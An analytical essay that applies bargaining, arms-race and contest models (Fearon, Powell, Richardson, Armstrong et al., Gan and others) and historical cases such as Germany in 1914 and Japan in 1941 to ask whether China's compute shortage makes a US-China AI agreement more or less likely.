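A state can be weak in AI and still lose little by waiting for a deal. China has far fewer chips than the United States, but it also spends a much smaller share of its GDP on AI. If it also expects to have good domestic chips in a few years, it may think another year without a deal would do it little harm. But it would also go without whatever the deal would have brought, such as reliable access to Nvidia's chips. The United States may lose little by waiting too, since investors pay for most of the race and stopping it would hurt the economy.

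The standoff could be long if neither side loses much by waiting. Fearon gives an example in which both sides know the losses from waiting, the discount rate is 10%, and each side loses five times the yearly difference between the two deals for every year without agreement. Even in the slowest solution, they agree within a year 63% of the time, and the average delay is a year. By his formula, doubling one side's losses would cut the average delay to eight months. So a shortage can bring an agreement sooner if it raises a state's losses from each year of waiting, but not necessarily if it only lowers the state's chance of eventually winning.

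The length of an agreement also affects how long a state will hold out for better terms. Suppose that holding out would win a clause worth 5 a year, and each year of delay costs 10. Ignoring discounting, the clause is worth 10 in a two-year agreement, which justifies at most one year of delay, and 50 in a ten-year agreement, which could justify five. Earlier theorists had stressed that states that care about the future find it easier to cooperate, because they can punish cheating later. Fearon agrees that caring about the future makes deals easier to enforce, but shows that it also gives each side a reason to bargain harder over the terms.

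By this logic, a licence to sell one generation of chips should be easier to settle than a permanent cap on frontier training, because the chips will be outdated in a few years, while a cap could fix the two countries' relative positions for decades. A permanent cap would also have to be enforceable. If neither side thinks it could detect cheating, neither has much reason to bargain seriously, and they may sign something vague instead.

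A state that would suffer more if a deal collapsed is also more likely to keep the deal, even if it is lopsided. A country short of chips could become less likely to do so once its own chip factories catch up.

### How far two rivals can cut back

Even when both sides want to spend less, they may not dare to go below a certain level. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) models two states that repeatedly choose how much to arm and whether to attack. Arms deter attacks, can take territory, and give a state more influence over other disputes. The states can cooperate by limiting their arms, but only down to the level below which one of them would do better by breaking out of the agreement and attacking. Fearon calls this limit the "war constraint".

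The spending itself can tighten the constraint. If a state gets 50 from the status quo and spends 5 on arms, peace is worth 45 to it. If attacking would be worth 42, it stays at peace. But if deterring its rival came to cost 10, peace would be worth only 40, less than attacking. The rival would then have to arm more to deter an attack, which would lower the value of peace for the rival too. An expensive race can therefore make a state both more dangerous and keener on a deal.

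In *Arming and Arms Races*, an earlier draft on the same subject, Fearon (2011) models arms as accumulating over time, as chips do. Two equally strong states may build up until they reach the first level at which one period of breaking out would bring too little advantage to be worth it, because a single period's additions make less difference once both have large stocks.

At the rate AI compute is now growing, a country that kept buying chips for a year after its rival stopped would gain a little over four months on it. That lead may not be worth breaking an agreement for if progress is steady, but it could be worth a great deal if AI were about to speed up its own development. A country could also break out by training a better model without attacking anyone, and its rival might not notice for some time.

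If a chip shortage kept China from breaking out quickly, the United States could accept fairly low limits without much fear of being overtaken. China would have more to fear, because American companies could resume buying chips at a pace it could not match. The weaker side may then reject low limits unless it gets some protection against a break-out, even though it is less able to keep racing.

### Accepting less and reaching agreement

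A shortage lowers a state's reservation value, which makes the state willing to accept worse terms. But the shortage can make an agreement either more or less likely.

A compute shortage can make a deal possible when only a few deals are practical. Suppose the only workable deal gives A 85. In the first example, B refuses because it will not let A have more than 80. After B loses compute, it will let A have up to 100, so the deal becomes possible. But the same shortage can prevent a deal if it leads A to ask for too much or creates a commitment problem, in which B cannot trust A to stop at 85 once B is even weaker.

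An agreement can also become easier without the terms shifting towards either side. If p is 0.7 and the cost of competing doubles to 20 for both A and B, the range widens from 60–80 to 50–90, but its midpoint stays at 70. A slump in AI investment that hurt the United States and China equally might have this effect.

This distinction also limits what we can learn from historical cases. If a nearly bankrupt state signed a bad treaty, that is evidence that it was willing to accept less. To learn whether shortages make agreements more common, we would also have to count the states that ran short of money but kept competing, which are harder to identify because they signed no treaty.

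## Race models in which one side can spend less

In the bargaining model, the cost of competing is fixed. In a race, each side chooses how much to spend and adjusts to its rival's spending. A limit on one side therefore changes what both sides do, and it can make the other side less interested in a deal.

### Richardson's equations

The British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson wrote one of the first mathematical models of an arms race in 1919. In his model, as Fearon describes it, a country builds arms at a rate that depends on how threatened it feels and on how much its people resist paying. If x and y are the two countries' stocks of arms, they change over time as follows:

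dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms, and a and b measure how strongly the burden of its own arms restrains it. The terms g and h stand for grievances or ambitions that would make a country arm even if its rival had no weapons.

Arms settle at a steady level only if ab is greater than kl, that is, if the burden of arms outweighs the two countries' reactions to each other. If k = l = 1, a = b = 2 and g = h = 3, both countries settle at 3. If strain on the first country's economy then raises a to 3, it settles at 1.8 and its rival at 2.4. The first country cuts back because arms have become harder to afford, and the rival cuts back because its opponent has fewer arms.

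Greater strain in one country can stop a race that would otherwise go on forever. If k = l = 2 and a = b = 1.5, then ab (2.25) is less than kl (4), so both stocks grow without limit. Doubling a to 3 raises ab to 4.5, which is greater than kl, and the two countries' stocks settle at 21 and 30.

American companies have built more AI compute during China's chip shortage, though they would have built less if they were mainly reacting to China. America's share of new compute has kept rising, and Moody's expects the biggest American companies to spend even more in 2027. These companies build mostly to serve their customers and compete with each other. In Richardson's terms, America's k (how strongly it reacts to a rival's buildup) is small and its g (its motivation to build regardless of the rival) is large. If k were zero, a Chinese shortage would have no effect on American building.

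The equations also leave out choice. Neither country has a goal or looks ahead, so neither can offer a deal, or notice that the other is running out of money and spend more to exhaust it. Fearon makes a similar criticism and adds that the countries have no option to attack.

In his own draft model of arming, states do choose, and the outcome is harder to predict when one can build faster than the other. Unless the faster state is strong enough to attack at once, both build at first. After that, each builds only with some probability. The faster state gains from building more only if the slower one fails to keep up, and the slower one needs to build only if the faster one might. The race can end in war or in a stable balance in which the faster builder holds more weapons.

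### A contest with a spending cap

A simpler way to give the two sides goals is to let them compete for a prize. Let A and B compete for one worth 100, and suppose that each side's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If A spends x and B spends y, A's expected net gain is:

100x / (x + y) − x

A should spend until one more unit would add only one unit to its expected winnings, which happens at x = 10√y − y. B follows the same rule. With no limit on either side, each spends 25, wins half the time and nets 25 on average. Dividing the prize instead would save them 50 in total, so the bargaining range is 50 wide.

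If B can spend at most 9, A's best reply is to spend 30 − 9 = 21. A then wins 70% of the time and nets 49, while B nets 30 − 9 = 21. A deal would now save the two sides only 30 in total, so the cap has weakened their incentive to agree.

It has also changed A's position far more than B's. The smallest share A will accept has risen from 25 to 49, while B's minimum has fallen from 25 to 21. B wins less often, but the 16 it saves by spending less on the race makes up for most of that loss, assuming it has a good use for the money.

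This is consistent with the earlier result that a higher cost of competing widens the bargaining range, because the width of the range is always the amount the two sides would save by not competing. In the earlier example, B paid more for worse chips and kept competing, so the potential saving rose. Under a cap, B has to spend less and A responds by spending less too, so the potential saving falls. The table compares the cap with two cases in which B's chips double in price.

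| Case | A spends | B spends | A nets | B nets | Saving from a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| B can spend at most 9 | 21 | 9 | 49 | 21 | 30 |
| B pays double and buys less | 22 | 22 | 44 | 11 | 44 |
| B pays double and buys as much as before | 25 | 50 | 25 | 0 | 75 |

The range widens only in the last case. B would do better to cut back, so it would behave this way only if it felt it had to match A regardless of the expense.

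Chinese companies have faced both kinds of shortage. Tencent's spending dipped in 2025 when it could not get chips, which is the effect of a cap. In 2026, resellers asked inflated prices for Nvidia servers, which is closer to the case in the bottom row.

The amount of compute B ends up with is a poor guide to how much it would concede. When chip prices double, B buys less but still gets 11 units of compute, compared with 9 under the cap, yet its net gain is only about half as large. Going by this example, a rule that makes Chinese labs pay more for chips should lead to bigger concessions than one that stops them from buying.

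The effect of a cap also depends on how much a small lead matters. Contest models often raise each side's spending to a power before comparing the two amounts, and a higher power makes a small lead more likely to decide the contest. With a power of two and no cap, each side spends 50 and nets nothing. If B can spend only 9, A spends about 23 and nets about 64, and B nets about 4. B does slightly better with the cap because it keeps B out of a race in which spending cancels out the expected gains. The saving from a deal falls from 100 to 32.

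### Races in which haste is dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race that can itself cause a disaster, a possibility that a contest for a prize leaves out. Most later work on AI races starts from this model. Each team has a level of capability, which depends on its talent, money and other resources, and chooses a level of precautions from zero to one. A team's speed is its capability minus its precautions. The fastest team wins, and its level of precautions is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. A disaster leaves every team with nothing. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams.

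When two teams know each other's capability, the leader's level of precautions equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of one. If the lead is 0.2 and e is 0.5, the leader takes precautions of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If it took more, the follower, whose own precautions are 0.2, would overtake it. If the lead doubles to 0.4, the leader can take precautions of 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to 20%. If the teams are equally capable, neither takes any precautions.

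Less compute for the follower therefore makes the race safer without any agreement, as long as the shortage widens the lead. The leader also has less to gain from a safety agreement, much as A had less to gain from a deal once B's spending was capped.

According to *Racing to the Precipice*, more teams and more enmity between them can both increase the danger. A funding crash that left fewer frontier developers would reduce it. The danger also grows when teams know more about each other. A team that could have hoped its lead was comfortable will cut its precautions if it learns that its rival is just behind.

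In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) study the same trade-off between safety and speed for states building a dangerous military technology. They compare what happens when capabilities are unknown, known only to the state that has them, or public. Their abstract reports that revealing capabilities can lower the risk if states discover they are far apart, because they then compete less, but can raise it if they discover they are close. They also find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the odds of winning.

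Better information about China's chips could therefore ease the race or intensify it. An inspection that confirmed the bottom of ChinaTalk's range for China's total compute would give Washington a reason to relax, while one that confirmed the top would give it a reason to race harder. Beijing can't know how Washington would react to the true figure, which gives it another reason to be wary of inspections.

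The follower may also decide not to use a risky technology. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states that can deploy a technology before they have learned how to make it safe. If the follower is not very capable, or the two states are only moderately hostile, the follower does not deploy the technology unless it catches up with the leader. The leader does not have to concede anything to get this restraint, so a leader that expected it would have little reason to offer chips in exchange.

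### Whether each side would rather pause

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is different. They accept racing advocates' assumptions that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and care most about survival. They argue that, under these assumptions, racing risks war between great powers, loss of control of the AI, and a dangerous concentration of power inside the winning country.

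States with these beliefs would race only if they expected their rival to race. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least one in nine likely to do the same, so even fairly weak inspections could give it enough confidence to hold back.

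But the argument depends on these numbers, which are only examples. If racing alone were worth 12 instead of 2, the same table would be a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) supports the more optimistic reading, arguing that people overestimate the benefits of racing and that when one country races, its opponents become more likely to race.

One of Katzke and Futerman's examples shows how a shortage of compute could matter, although they don't model one. In the example, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. It builds anyway because it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, which it considers equally disastrous. If a chip shortage cut that chance to 5%, the United States would be safer holding back. The shortage would make the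 leader more willing to stop, at least for as long as the leader expected the shortage to last. But the follower might try to disrupt the leader's project, as Katzke and Futerman warn a state may do when it can't keep pace.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a May 2026 preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, works out when a moratorium on superintelligence is in each state's own interest. In its model, two states each choose whether to pause or race. Pausing is assumed to be completely safe. Racing makes a state more likely to win but carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. The gap between the states combines compute, research progress and GDP. A safe win is worth 1, and the loss from a catastrophe, C, can be greater than 1.

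Each state pauses if it thinks C is high enough. The table applies the model's formulas to a winner-take-all case with moderate uncertainty about who will win (0.2 on the model's scale). A gap of 0.2 gives the leader a 73% chance of winning when both states make the same choice.

| Smallest C at which a state pauses | No gap | Gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader, if the follower pauses | 0.76 | 0 |
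| Leader, if the follower races | 2.2 | 0.70 |
| Follower, if the leader pauses | 0.76 | 1.6 |
| Follower, if the leader races | 2.2 | 3.6 |

So a gap makes the leader more willing to pause and the follower less willing. If the follower races while the leader pauses, the follower's chance of winning rises from 27% to 44%, and its racing creates a 7% risk of catastrophe. If the leader races while the follower pauses, the leader's chance rises from 73% to 85%, and its racing creates a 13% risk. Because the follower gains more from racing and adds less risk, a catastrophe would have to be worse to deter the follower than to deter the leader.

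This is a serious problem for the idea that a shortage of compute makes a state more willing to accept limits. In the example, if C is 1, two equal states could both pause, although each would have to trust the other. With the gap, the leader pauses but the follower races. At higher levels of C, a follower's shortage does remove the need for trust, because the leader will pause whatever the follower does.

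The leader could make up for the follower's reluctance by promising to share the benefits. If a safe loser kept 30% of the prize instead of nothing, the follower would agree to a mutual pause at a C of 0.8 instead of 1.6. A leader may therefore have to offer a weaker rival more to get it to stop.

The preprint is limited because its states choose once and never reconsider, and its 15% risk is a loose reading of surveys of AI researchers. Its model also leaves out the financial cost of racing, so a shortage matters only if it changes the gap between leader and follower. A follower that found the race ruinously expensive might well accept a pause that it refuses in the model.

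*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much gloomier result, in which states race however large the catastrophe would be. In its model, a state compares moving first with letting its rival move first. If both choices lead to the same shared risk, the risk cancels out and only the advantage of being first is left. Whether this is right depends on how much one state's restraint lowers the risk of catastrophe. Restraint by one state lowers it little if both could build the dangerous system within months of each other, but if the follower won't have enough compute to build it for years, the leader's restraint lowers the risk a great deal and the risk no longer cancels out.

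*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, while safety research catches up in the background. When the firms show restraint, all of it comes from the leader, which goes a certain distance beyond what is known to be safe, then pauses until safety research or the follower catches up. The follower develops at full speed throughout. A follower with less compute would take longer to catch up, so the leader could pause for longer, but the follower would still have no reason to slow down.

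*The IAEA Solution* describes a deal in which the follower agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Keeping the deal is in both sides' interest, so nobody has to enforce it. But when the rewards of being ahead are high, the deal prevents a race only for some sizes of the gap between leader and follower. Tighter chip controls could therefore make such a deal possible or rule it out, depending on how large the gap was to begin with.

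### How long an agreement to pause can last

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) asks how long two countries could keep an agreement to pause if either might secretly restart. His model begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A leading country running at full speed gets from the first stage to the second in 18 months, with its compute doubling every six months. Research speed grows only with the square root of compute, so four times as many chips make research twice as fast.

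The follower starts six months behind. It advances through its own research and through diffusion, which is learning from the leader's work. Diffusion closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month and at first accounts for 81% of the follower's progress.

If the leader halts, the follower catches up in 12 months rather than six. As the gap narrows there is less left to copy, and the follower has to rely on its own slow research. In a simplified version with constant speeds, the catch-up time is:

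T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

Here G is the gap, δ is the share of it that diffusion closes each month, and a is the speed of the follower's own research. More compute raises a and shortens T. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months without diffusion. That is less than the six-month lag because the follower would make the same progress with more chips than the leader had at the time.

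The leader can therefore stop for a year without any agreement. In Gan's scenario, this pause cuts the chance of a global catastrophe from 80% to 29%, provided the leader continues safety research. If the follower also pauses for that year, the chance falls only slightly further, to 27%. The follower's agreement matters much more in a longer pause, since a two-year pause by both countries lowers the chance to 7%. These figures assume that the first country to finish can also make the other's AI safe. Without that assumption, the chance of catastrophe after the two-year pause is 79%.

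#### Why the time to respond shrinks

During the pause, both countries freeze their AI but keep adding chips. The capability gap stays the same, but a country that secretly restarts in the second year has more compute than it would have had in the first, so it catches up faster. The other country has less time to notice and respond, and has to pay for more monitoring to deter cheating.

Gan sets the value of keeping the agreement at 2.5 for each country, before the cost of monitoring, and the value of an open race at 1.0. Cheating is worth 3.2 to a country that isn't caught in time, while a country that is caught ends up in the open race. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of getting caught in time reaches about 32%, because its expected value is then 2.5, the same as keeping the agreement.

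Reaching 32% takes little monitoring when a country has 12 months to respond, and twice as much when it has six. Each country gains 1.5 more from the agreement than from racing, so it will spend no more than that on monitoring. At the cost Gan assumes, monitoring reaches this limit 18.9 months into the pause, when the catch-up time has fallen to 6.89 months.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time, in months | Value of the agreement after paying for monitoring | Value of an open race |
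|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 | 1.0 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 | 1.0 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 | 1.0 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 | 1.0 |

By month 24, monitoring could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring. The agreement fails even if neither country has cheated and the visible gap has not changed.

If compute doubled every three months instead of six, the agreement would last only until month 10.9. A slump in investment would make it last longer. Epoch AI's estimated growth rate implies that compute doubles only about every nine months, which would also give the countries more time than Gan's example does. An agreement that limited new chips as well as new models would slow compute growth directly. Cheaper monitoring would also make the agreement last much longer. At half the assumed cost, it lasts until at least month 31.8, and at double the cost it never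 starts.

#### What a smaller supply of compute does to the agreement

A follower that has equal compute but is still six months behind needs about 2.7 times as much monitoring as the follower in the main example, and no agreement is possible at the assumed cost. At half that cost, an agreement could start, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months. A lasting agreement is easier to make with a country that is well behind in compute, because it can't break out quickly.

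The follower in the main example does its own research only as fast as 1.7% of the leader's compute would allow. China has more than that, about 6% of American compute by IFP's ratio of 16 to one. If both countries used the same share of their chips for research, the square-root rule would put China's own research at a quarter of the American speed. In Gan's closest worked case, the follower's speed is 27% of the leader's. That follower catches up in 9.1 months, and the agreement lasts only until month 8.

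Limiting diffusion gives the leader more time than limiting chips does. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens the catch-up time from 12 to 13.5 months, while halving the rate of diffusion lengthens it to 14.9 months. The two cuts are not the same size, but the defences American labs are building against distillation could matter as much to an agreement as export controls do.

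A compute shortage could also shorten the agreement by changing what each side expects from a race. In the main example, each country expects half of the control over the outcome if they race. If the leader expects 55%, the agreement lasts until month 10.8, and at 60% it lasts until month 2.9. A follower that expects less from the future has less to lose, so it is more tempted to cheat. Gan varies the catch-up time and the leader's share separately, but a real shortage would probably change both, and the model doesn't show which effect would be larger.

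#### How much weight the dates can bear

The dates are illustrative, as Gan says. The speed of AI progress, the risk of catastrophe and the 12-month catch-up time come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan had no evidence to guide his choice of how much the countries value survival and control.

The dates also depend heavily on the inputs. The game in the main example uses a 40% chance of catastrophe in an open race, while the scenario itself implies 80%. At 80%, the agreement can't start until month 6.1 and fails at month 10.4. The start is delayed because racing would be so dangerous that neither country would believe the other's threat to resume racing. In a milder scenario, where racing carries a 28% risk, the benefit of avoiding the race is so much smaller that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1.

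The claim that the time to respond shrinks as chips accumulate is much more robust. It holds in every variation Gan tries in which there is any time to respond at the start. However, it assumes that the leader loses decisively once the follower reaches the frozen frontier. In the main example, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader, but then has nobody to copy and slows down. The leader still reaches the end first, in month 39.6, even if it waits out the full three-year pause. If finishing first is what counts, this follower gains nothing decisive by breaking the agreement.

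## Why a constrained state may take risks instead of conceding

A government that is short of compute or money and expects its state to become much weaker may risk theft, sabotage or even war rather than accept any settlement its rival can offer.

### Why the leader's promises do not help

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) explains why states may fight instead of settling even when both know everything about each other's strength. Suppose A and B divide a benefit worth 100 every year, and A is getting stronger. B would settle today if it could count on a good share later. A would promise one, because fighting would destroy part of the benefit. But once A is stronger, it can break the promise without B being able to stop it. According to *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, both states would prefer such a guarantee to a destructive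 fight but know it would be worthless.

This limits what A can credibly offer B. A can hand over this year's entire benefit, but in later years it can offer only what is left after taking as much as it could win by fighting. If the total is less than B can expect from fighting now, B fights.

For example, suppose A and B are dividing a benefit worth 100 a year, and B has a 40% chance of winning a conflict now but only 20% from next year on. The winner takes the whole benefit for good, but the conflict permanently destroys 10% of it. If B strikes now, it expects 40% of 90, or 36 a year. If it waits, it gets at most 100 this year and 28 a year after that, because A could then expect 80% of 90, or 72 a year, by fighting. At a discount rate of 10%, striking is worth 396 and waiting at most 380, so B strikes even if A offers it the whole benefit this year.

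| Case | Value to B of striking now | Most B can get by waiting | B's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's chance falls from 40% to 20% next year | 396 | 380 | Strike |
| The same fall takes two years | 396 | 445 | Wait |
| B's chance falls only to 30% | 396 | 470 | Wait |
| Conflict destroys 20% of the benefit | 352 | 460 | Wait |

If states care a great deal about the future, B strikes when:

Δ(1 − d) > d

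Here Δ is the fall in B's chance of winning and d is the fraction of the benefit that conflict destroys. In the first row, 0.18 is greater than 0.10. A slower fall helps because A can hand over the full benefit for two years before gaining the advantage, although this matters less to a government that hardly discounts the future.

Better information does not solve this problem. Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it grew surer of what Hitler wanted. Inspecting China's chips might correct a mistaken estimate of its strength, but Beijing would still not know how Washington would behave five years later.

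Powell also disagrees with Fearon about prizes that the two sides cannot divide, which matters if only one country can be first to superintelligence. They could draw lots for such a prize, with the same odds as a war and none of the destruction. But the loser might refuse to accept the result, so Powell regards this too as a commitment problem.

Some concessions themselves cause the decline. If B gives up chips or accepts a cap on training, it will be weaker in the next negotiation, and A can ask for more. In Powell's version of this problem, B can accept a series of small concessions without a war. It fights only if a single step raises A's chance of winning by at least d/(1 − d), where d is the share of the benefit that conflict destroys. If d is 10%, the threshold is about 11 percentage points. A state might therefore agree to gradual limits on training but refuse to close its chip factories.

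The cost of competing can also make war tempting, as in Fearon's work on arming. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely would drive the United States either to war or to some form of dictatorship. He wrote that in that case the government would have to consider whether it had a duty to start a war at the best available moment, but he never started one.

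Either country could be in B's position. In *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?*, Liu and Wen (2021) interpret the trade war that the United States began in 2018 as an attempt to forestall China's rise. US chip controls since 2022 fit the same pattern, though the United States has also had other reasons for both policies.

### Debts that only victory can repay

Borrowing can rule out a settlement even if neither side is in decline. Slantchev (2012), in *Borrowed Power*, models two states that can borrow to arm before they bargain. Each repays its debt if they settle or if it wins a war, and defaults if it loses. A state therefore expects to repay less if it fights. No settlement is possible when:

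pA × DB + pB × DA > L

Here pA and pB are the two states' chances of winning, DA and DB are their debts, and L is what the war would destroy. The left side is the total debt the two states can expect to escape by fighting.

In one of Slantchev's examples, a poor state with resources of 5 faces a rich one with 90. The prize is worth 100, and war destroys 15 of it. The poor state borrows 33, which raises its chance of winning from about 4% to 26%. It then expects about 14 from war, after allowing for the debt. To do as well in peace, it would need 47, enough to repay the 33 and keep 14. The rich state expects 63 from war, so a peaceful deal that satisfied both would take 110, more than the prize is worth. Without borrowing, the poor state would get about 11 from a peaceful deal, which is less than the 14 it expects from war, so it prefers to borrow and fight.

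Not every poor state would do this. A state that is very good at turning money into military power can borrow and win concessions without a war, while one that is very bad at it gains too little from borrowing to make it worthwhile. War is still possible when lenders charge more to cover the risk of defeat, but under fewer conditions.

Slantchev's historical example is Sweden at the end of the Thirty Years War. The Swedish crown owed its soldiers large sums, and they refused to disband until they were paid. The crown demanded the money from the German states as part of the peace. The states refused at first, and the fighting went on until they agreed to pay 5 million talers. In the meantime, Swedish troops took an estimated 11 million in loot from Bregenz and Prague alone.

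The result depends on the state defaulting on its debt if it loses. If it had to repay whether it won or lost, the debt would be like money already spent, and Slantchev shows that a peaceful deal would then exist.

AI companies' debts meet this condition only in part. A lab that borrows heavily and then falls hopelessly behind may go bankrupt, leaving its lenders with the loss. If the two governments agree to cap AI development, the lab still owes the money but may never earn the revenue it was counting on. Its owners would rather keep racing, because winning is their best chance of repaying the debt and bankruptcy limits what they can lose.

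But the government, which decides whether to make a deal, does not owe this money, so it has no debt to escape by losing. If it guaranteed the loans, it would have to pay whether the companies failed because of a cap or because they lost the race, which is closer to a debt that a state has to repay in any case. The government could also compensate the companies if a deal was worth enough to it.

The argument is even weaker for China, because its independent labs raise money mainly by selling shares rather than borrowing, and Alibaba and Tencent could repay their debts. Slantchev's model therefore helps explain why American companies might resist a deal, but it gives little reason to expect Beijing to take a risk.

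### Germany before 1914

German leaders before the First World War feared the kind of decline that Powell describes. Russia planned to have a much larger army by 1917 and was using French loans to build railways towards the German border. The German foreign secretary later recorded that Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the General Staff, told him in the spring of 1914 that Russia would be too strong in two or three years and that Germany should fight while it still could.

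In *The Pity of War* (1998), the historian Niall Ferguson argues that limits on public spending contributed to this fear. Germany was rich, but its central government had trouble raising money. The member states kept most direct taxes, parliament resisted new ones, and the naval race with Britain had used up much of the budget. By Ferguson's figures, Germany spent a little under 4% of its national product on defence in 1913, compared with about 5% in France and Russia. He suggests that if Germany had spent more on its army, its generals would have felt safer and the war might not have happened.

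One objection is that Germany partly chose this limit. Its war ministers had long resisted a larger army because they would have had to recruit officers from outside the nobility and soldiers from the cities, where socialism was strong. When the government expanded the army in 1913, it raised about a billion marks through a one-off levy, mainly on wealth. It added more than 100,000 men, though the General Staff had wanted about 300,000.

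More spending might not have made Germany feel safer either. France lengthened military service from two years to three in 1913, partly in response to the German expansion, and Russia could have built up its forces faster. Historians disagree about whether Germany intended to fight a preventive war. Some think it backed Austria against Serbia hoping the conflict would stay local.

Moltke's reasoning fits Powell's model well, but it is much harder to show that a shortage of money caused it. Debt clearly mattered once the war had begun. Slantchev reports that German deficits averaged 25.9 billion marks a year between 1914 and 1918. The financial secretary, Karl Helfferich, planned to repay the debts with a massive indemnity, which Germany could collect only if it defeated its opponents.

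### Japan in 1941

Japan's shortage was more sudden. The country imported about four-fifths of its oil from the United States. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, Washington froze Japan's assets, which in practice ended oil sales. Britain and the Dutch government in exile took similar measures.

Estimates of Japan's oil stocks that year range from about 43 million to more than 50 million barrels. The navy's chief of staff, Nagano Osami, told the emperor at the end of July that the oil would last two years, or 18 months if Japan went to war. He wanted to strike early, although he was not sure Japan could win. In October he warned that the navy was burning 400 tons of oil an hour.

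Japan also faced a worsening naval balance. In late 1941 its fleet was about 70% as large as America's, but Japanese planners expected the American building programme to reduce that figure to about 30% by 1944.

The embargo made Japan more willing to concede. In November it offered to withdraw from southern Indochina in return for oil. But the United States also wanted Japan to leave China, where Japanese forces had been fighting for four years. The Japanese government had already decided to go to war in early December if the talks failed. Prime Minister Tojo Hideki feared that Japan would become a third-class power within two or three years if it did nothing.

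Domestic politics added to the pressure on Japan. Powell shows that a ruling faction may choose war over a deal that would suit the country as a whole, if victory would make the faction more likely to stay in power. Japan's army leaders would have found it hard to keep their position after abandoning China.

Japan is the stronger of the two cases because the shortage came first and its leaders discussed it when they chose war. However, oil differs from chips in two ways. Oil stocks run out, whereas chips keep working for years, so a country that loses access to new ones falls behind gradually. Japan could hope to replace the lost oil by seizing the Dutch East Indies, modern Indonesia, but China could not count on getting chips by seizing Taiwan's factories, which depend on foreign tools, materials and engineers and might not survive an invasion.

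### How a weaker state could strike in an AI race

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) expects states to sabotage any rival that seems close to using AI to dominate the others. A state could start with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs and go as far as bombing data centres. The paper calls the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and argues that the threat of sabotage can discourage states from trying to dominate.

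Sabotage is attractive to a state short of compute because it costs far less than matching the leader's spending. It may also prevent a larger conflict. Liu and Wen cite a 2021 model by Schram in which a declining state avoids war by using low-level conflict to slow its rival's rise. In the example above, B strikes if its decline takes one year but waits if sabotage can stretch the decline to two years.

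But the weaker state would have to know when its rival's project was becoming dangerous, and the rival could repair the damage and retaliate. China's rented compute, much of it in Johor, would be an easy target.

An advantage in attacking first makes deterrence less stable. If conflict destroys 10% of the benefit being divided, Powell's condition implies that no division is stable once attacking first raises a side's chance of winning by about six percentage points and being attacked first lowers it by the same amount. Researchers disagree about how likely preventive war over AI is. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) put *Superintelligence Strategy* at the high end and an article by Burdette and colleagues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* at the low end.

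China could also put pressure on Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. American controls have already cut Chinese companies off from the best ones, so Beijing has less to lose from disrupting the supply than it once did. But a blockade would do little to help China catch up, since even a year without new chips would shorten the American lead by only about four months. China would also lose chips for its other industries and risk a war with the United States.

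Theft is probably the most tempting option. A trained model is a set of files, and a copy would give a Chinese lab the result of very expensive research. Unlike distillation, it would include all of the model's parameters. Theft can be hard to prove and is unlikely to start a war. The lab would still need chips to run the model and would not necessarily learn how to build the next one.

A lab can also save time and compute by cutting its safety work. Patell and Guest warn that fear of an American advantage might lead other governments to develop AI more recklessly. The savings from cutting safety work would probably be small compared with the compute gap, but in Armstrong and colleagues' race model they could still cause the leader to cut its own precautions.

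### How a leader could reassure a weaker rival

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use AI to destroy them as independent states, even if it gained an overwhelming advantage. In their model, the leader is either restrained or aggressive, and only the leader knows which. The leader sends a signal, and the rival then decides whether to attack. If the rival does not attack, the leader gains the advantage and chooses whether to use it.

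In this model, a leading state cannot show its good intentions by spending money. An aggressive leader has even more to gain from avoiding an early attack than a restrained one, so it would spend the same amount and break its word later. This is true whether the leader pays at once or in instalments, because the cost does not depend on how it behaves.

A penalty for breaking the promise can work only if it is at least as large as what an aggressive leader would gain from dominance. The penalty could be damage to the leader's reputation or the loss of something it had handed over in advance. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. Patell and Guest also consider systems that would automatically disable important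 American assets if the United States struck first.

Both ideas fit the model in principle, but the model does not show that a large enough penalty is practical. AI could make the United States so rich that it no longer cared about the chips, or so strong that it could take them back by force. Patell and Guest call these mechanisms speculative and think Washington is very unlikely to accept them today.

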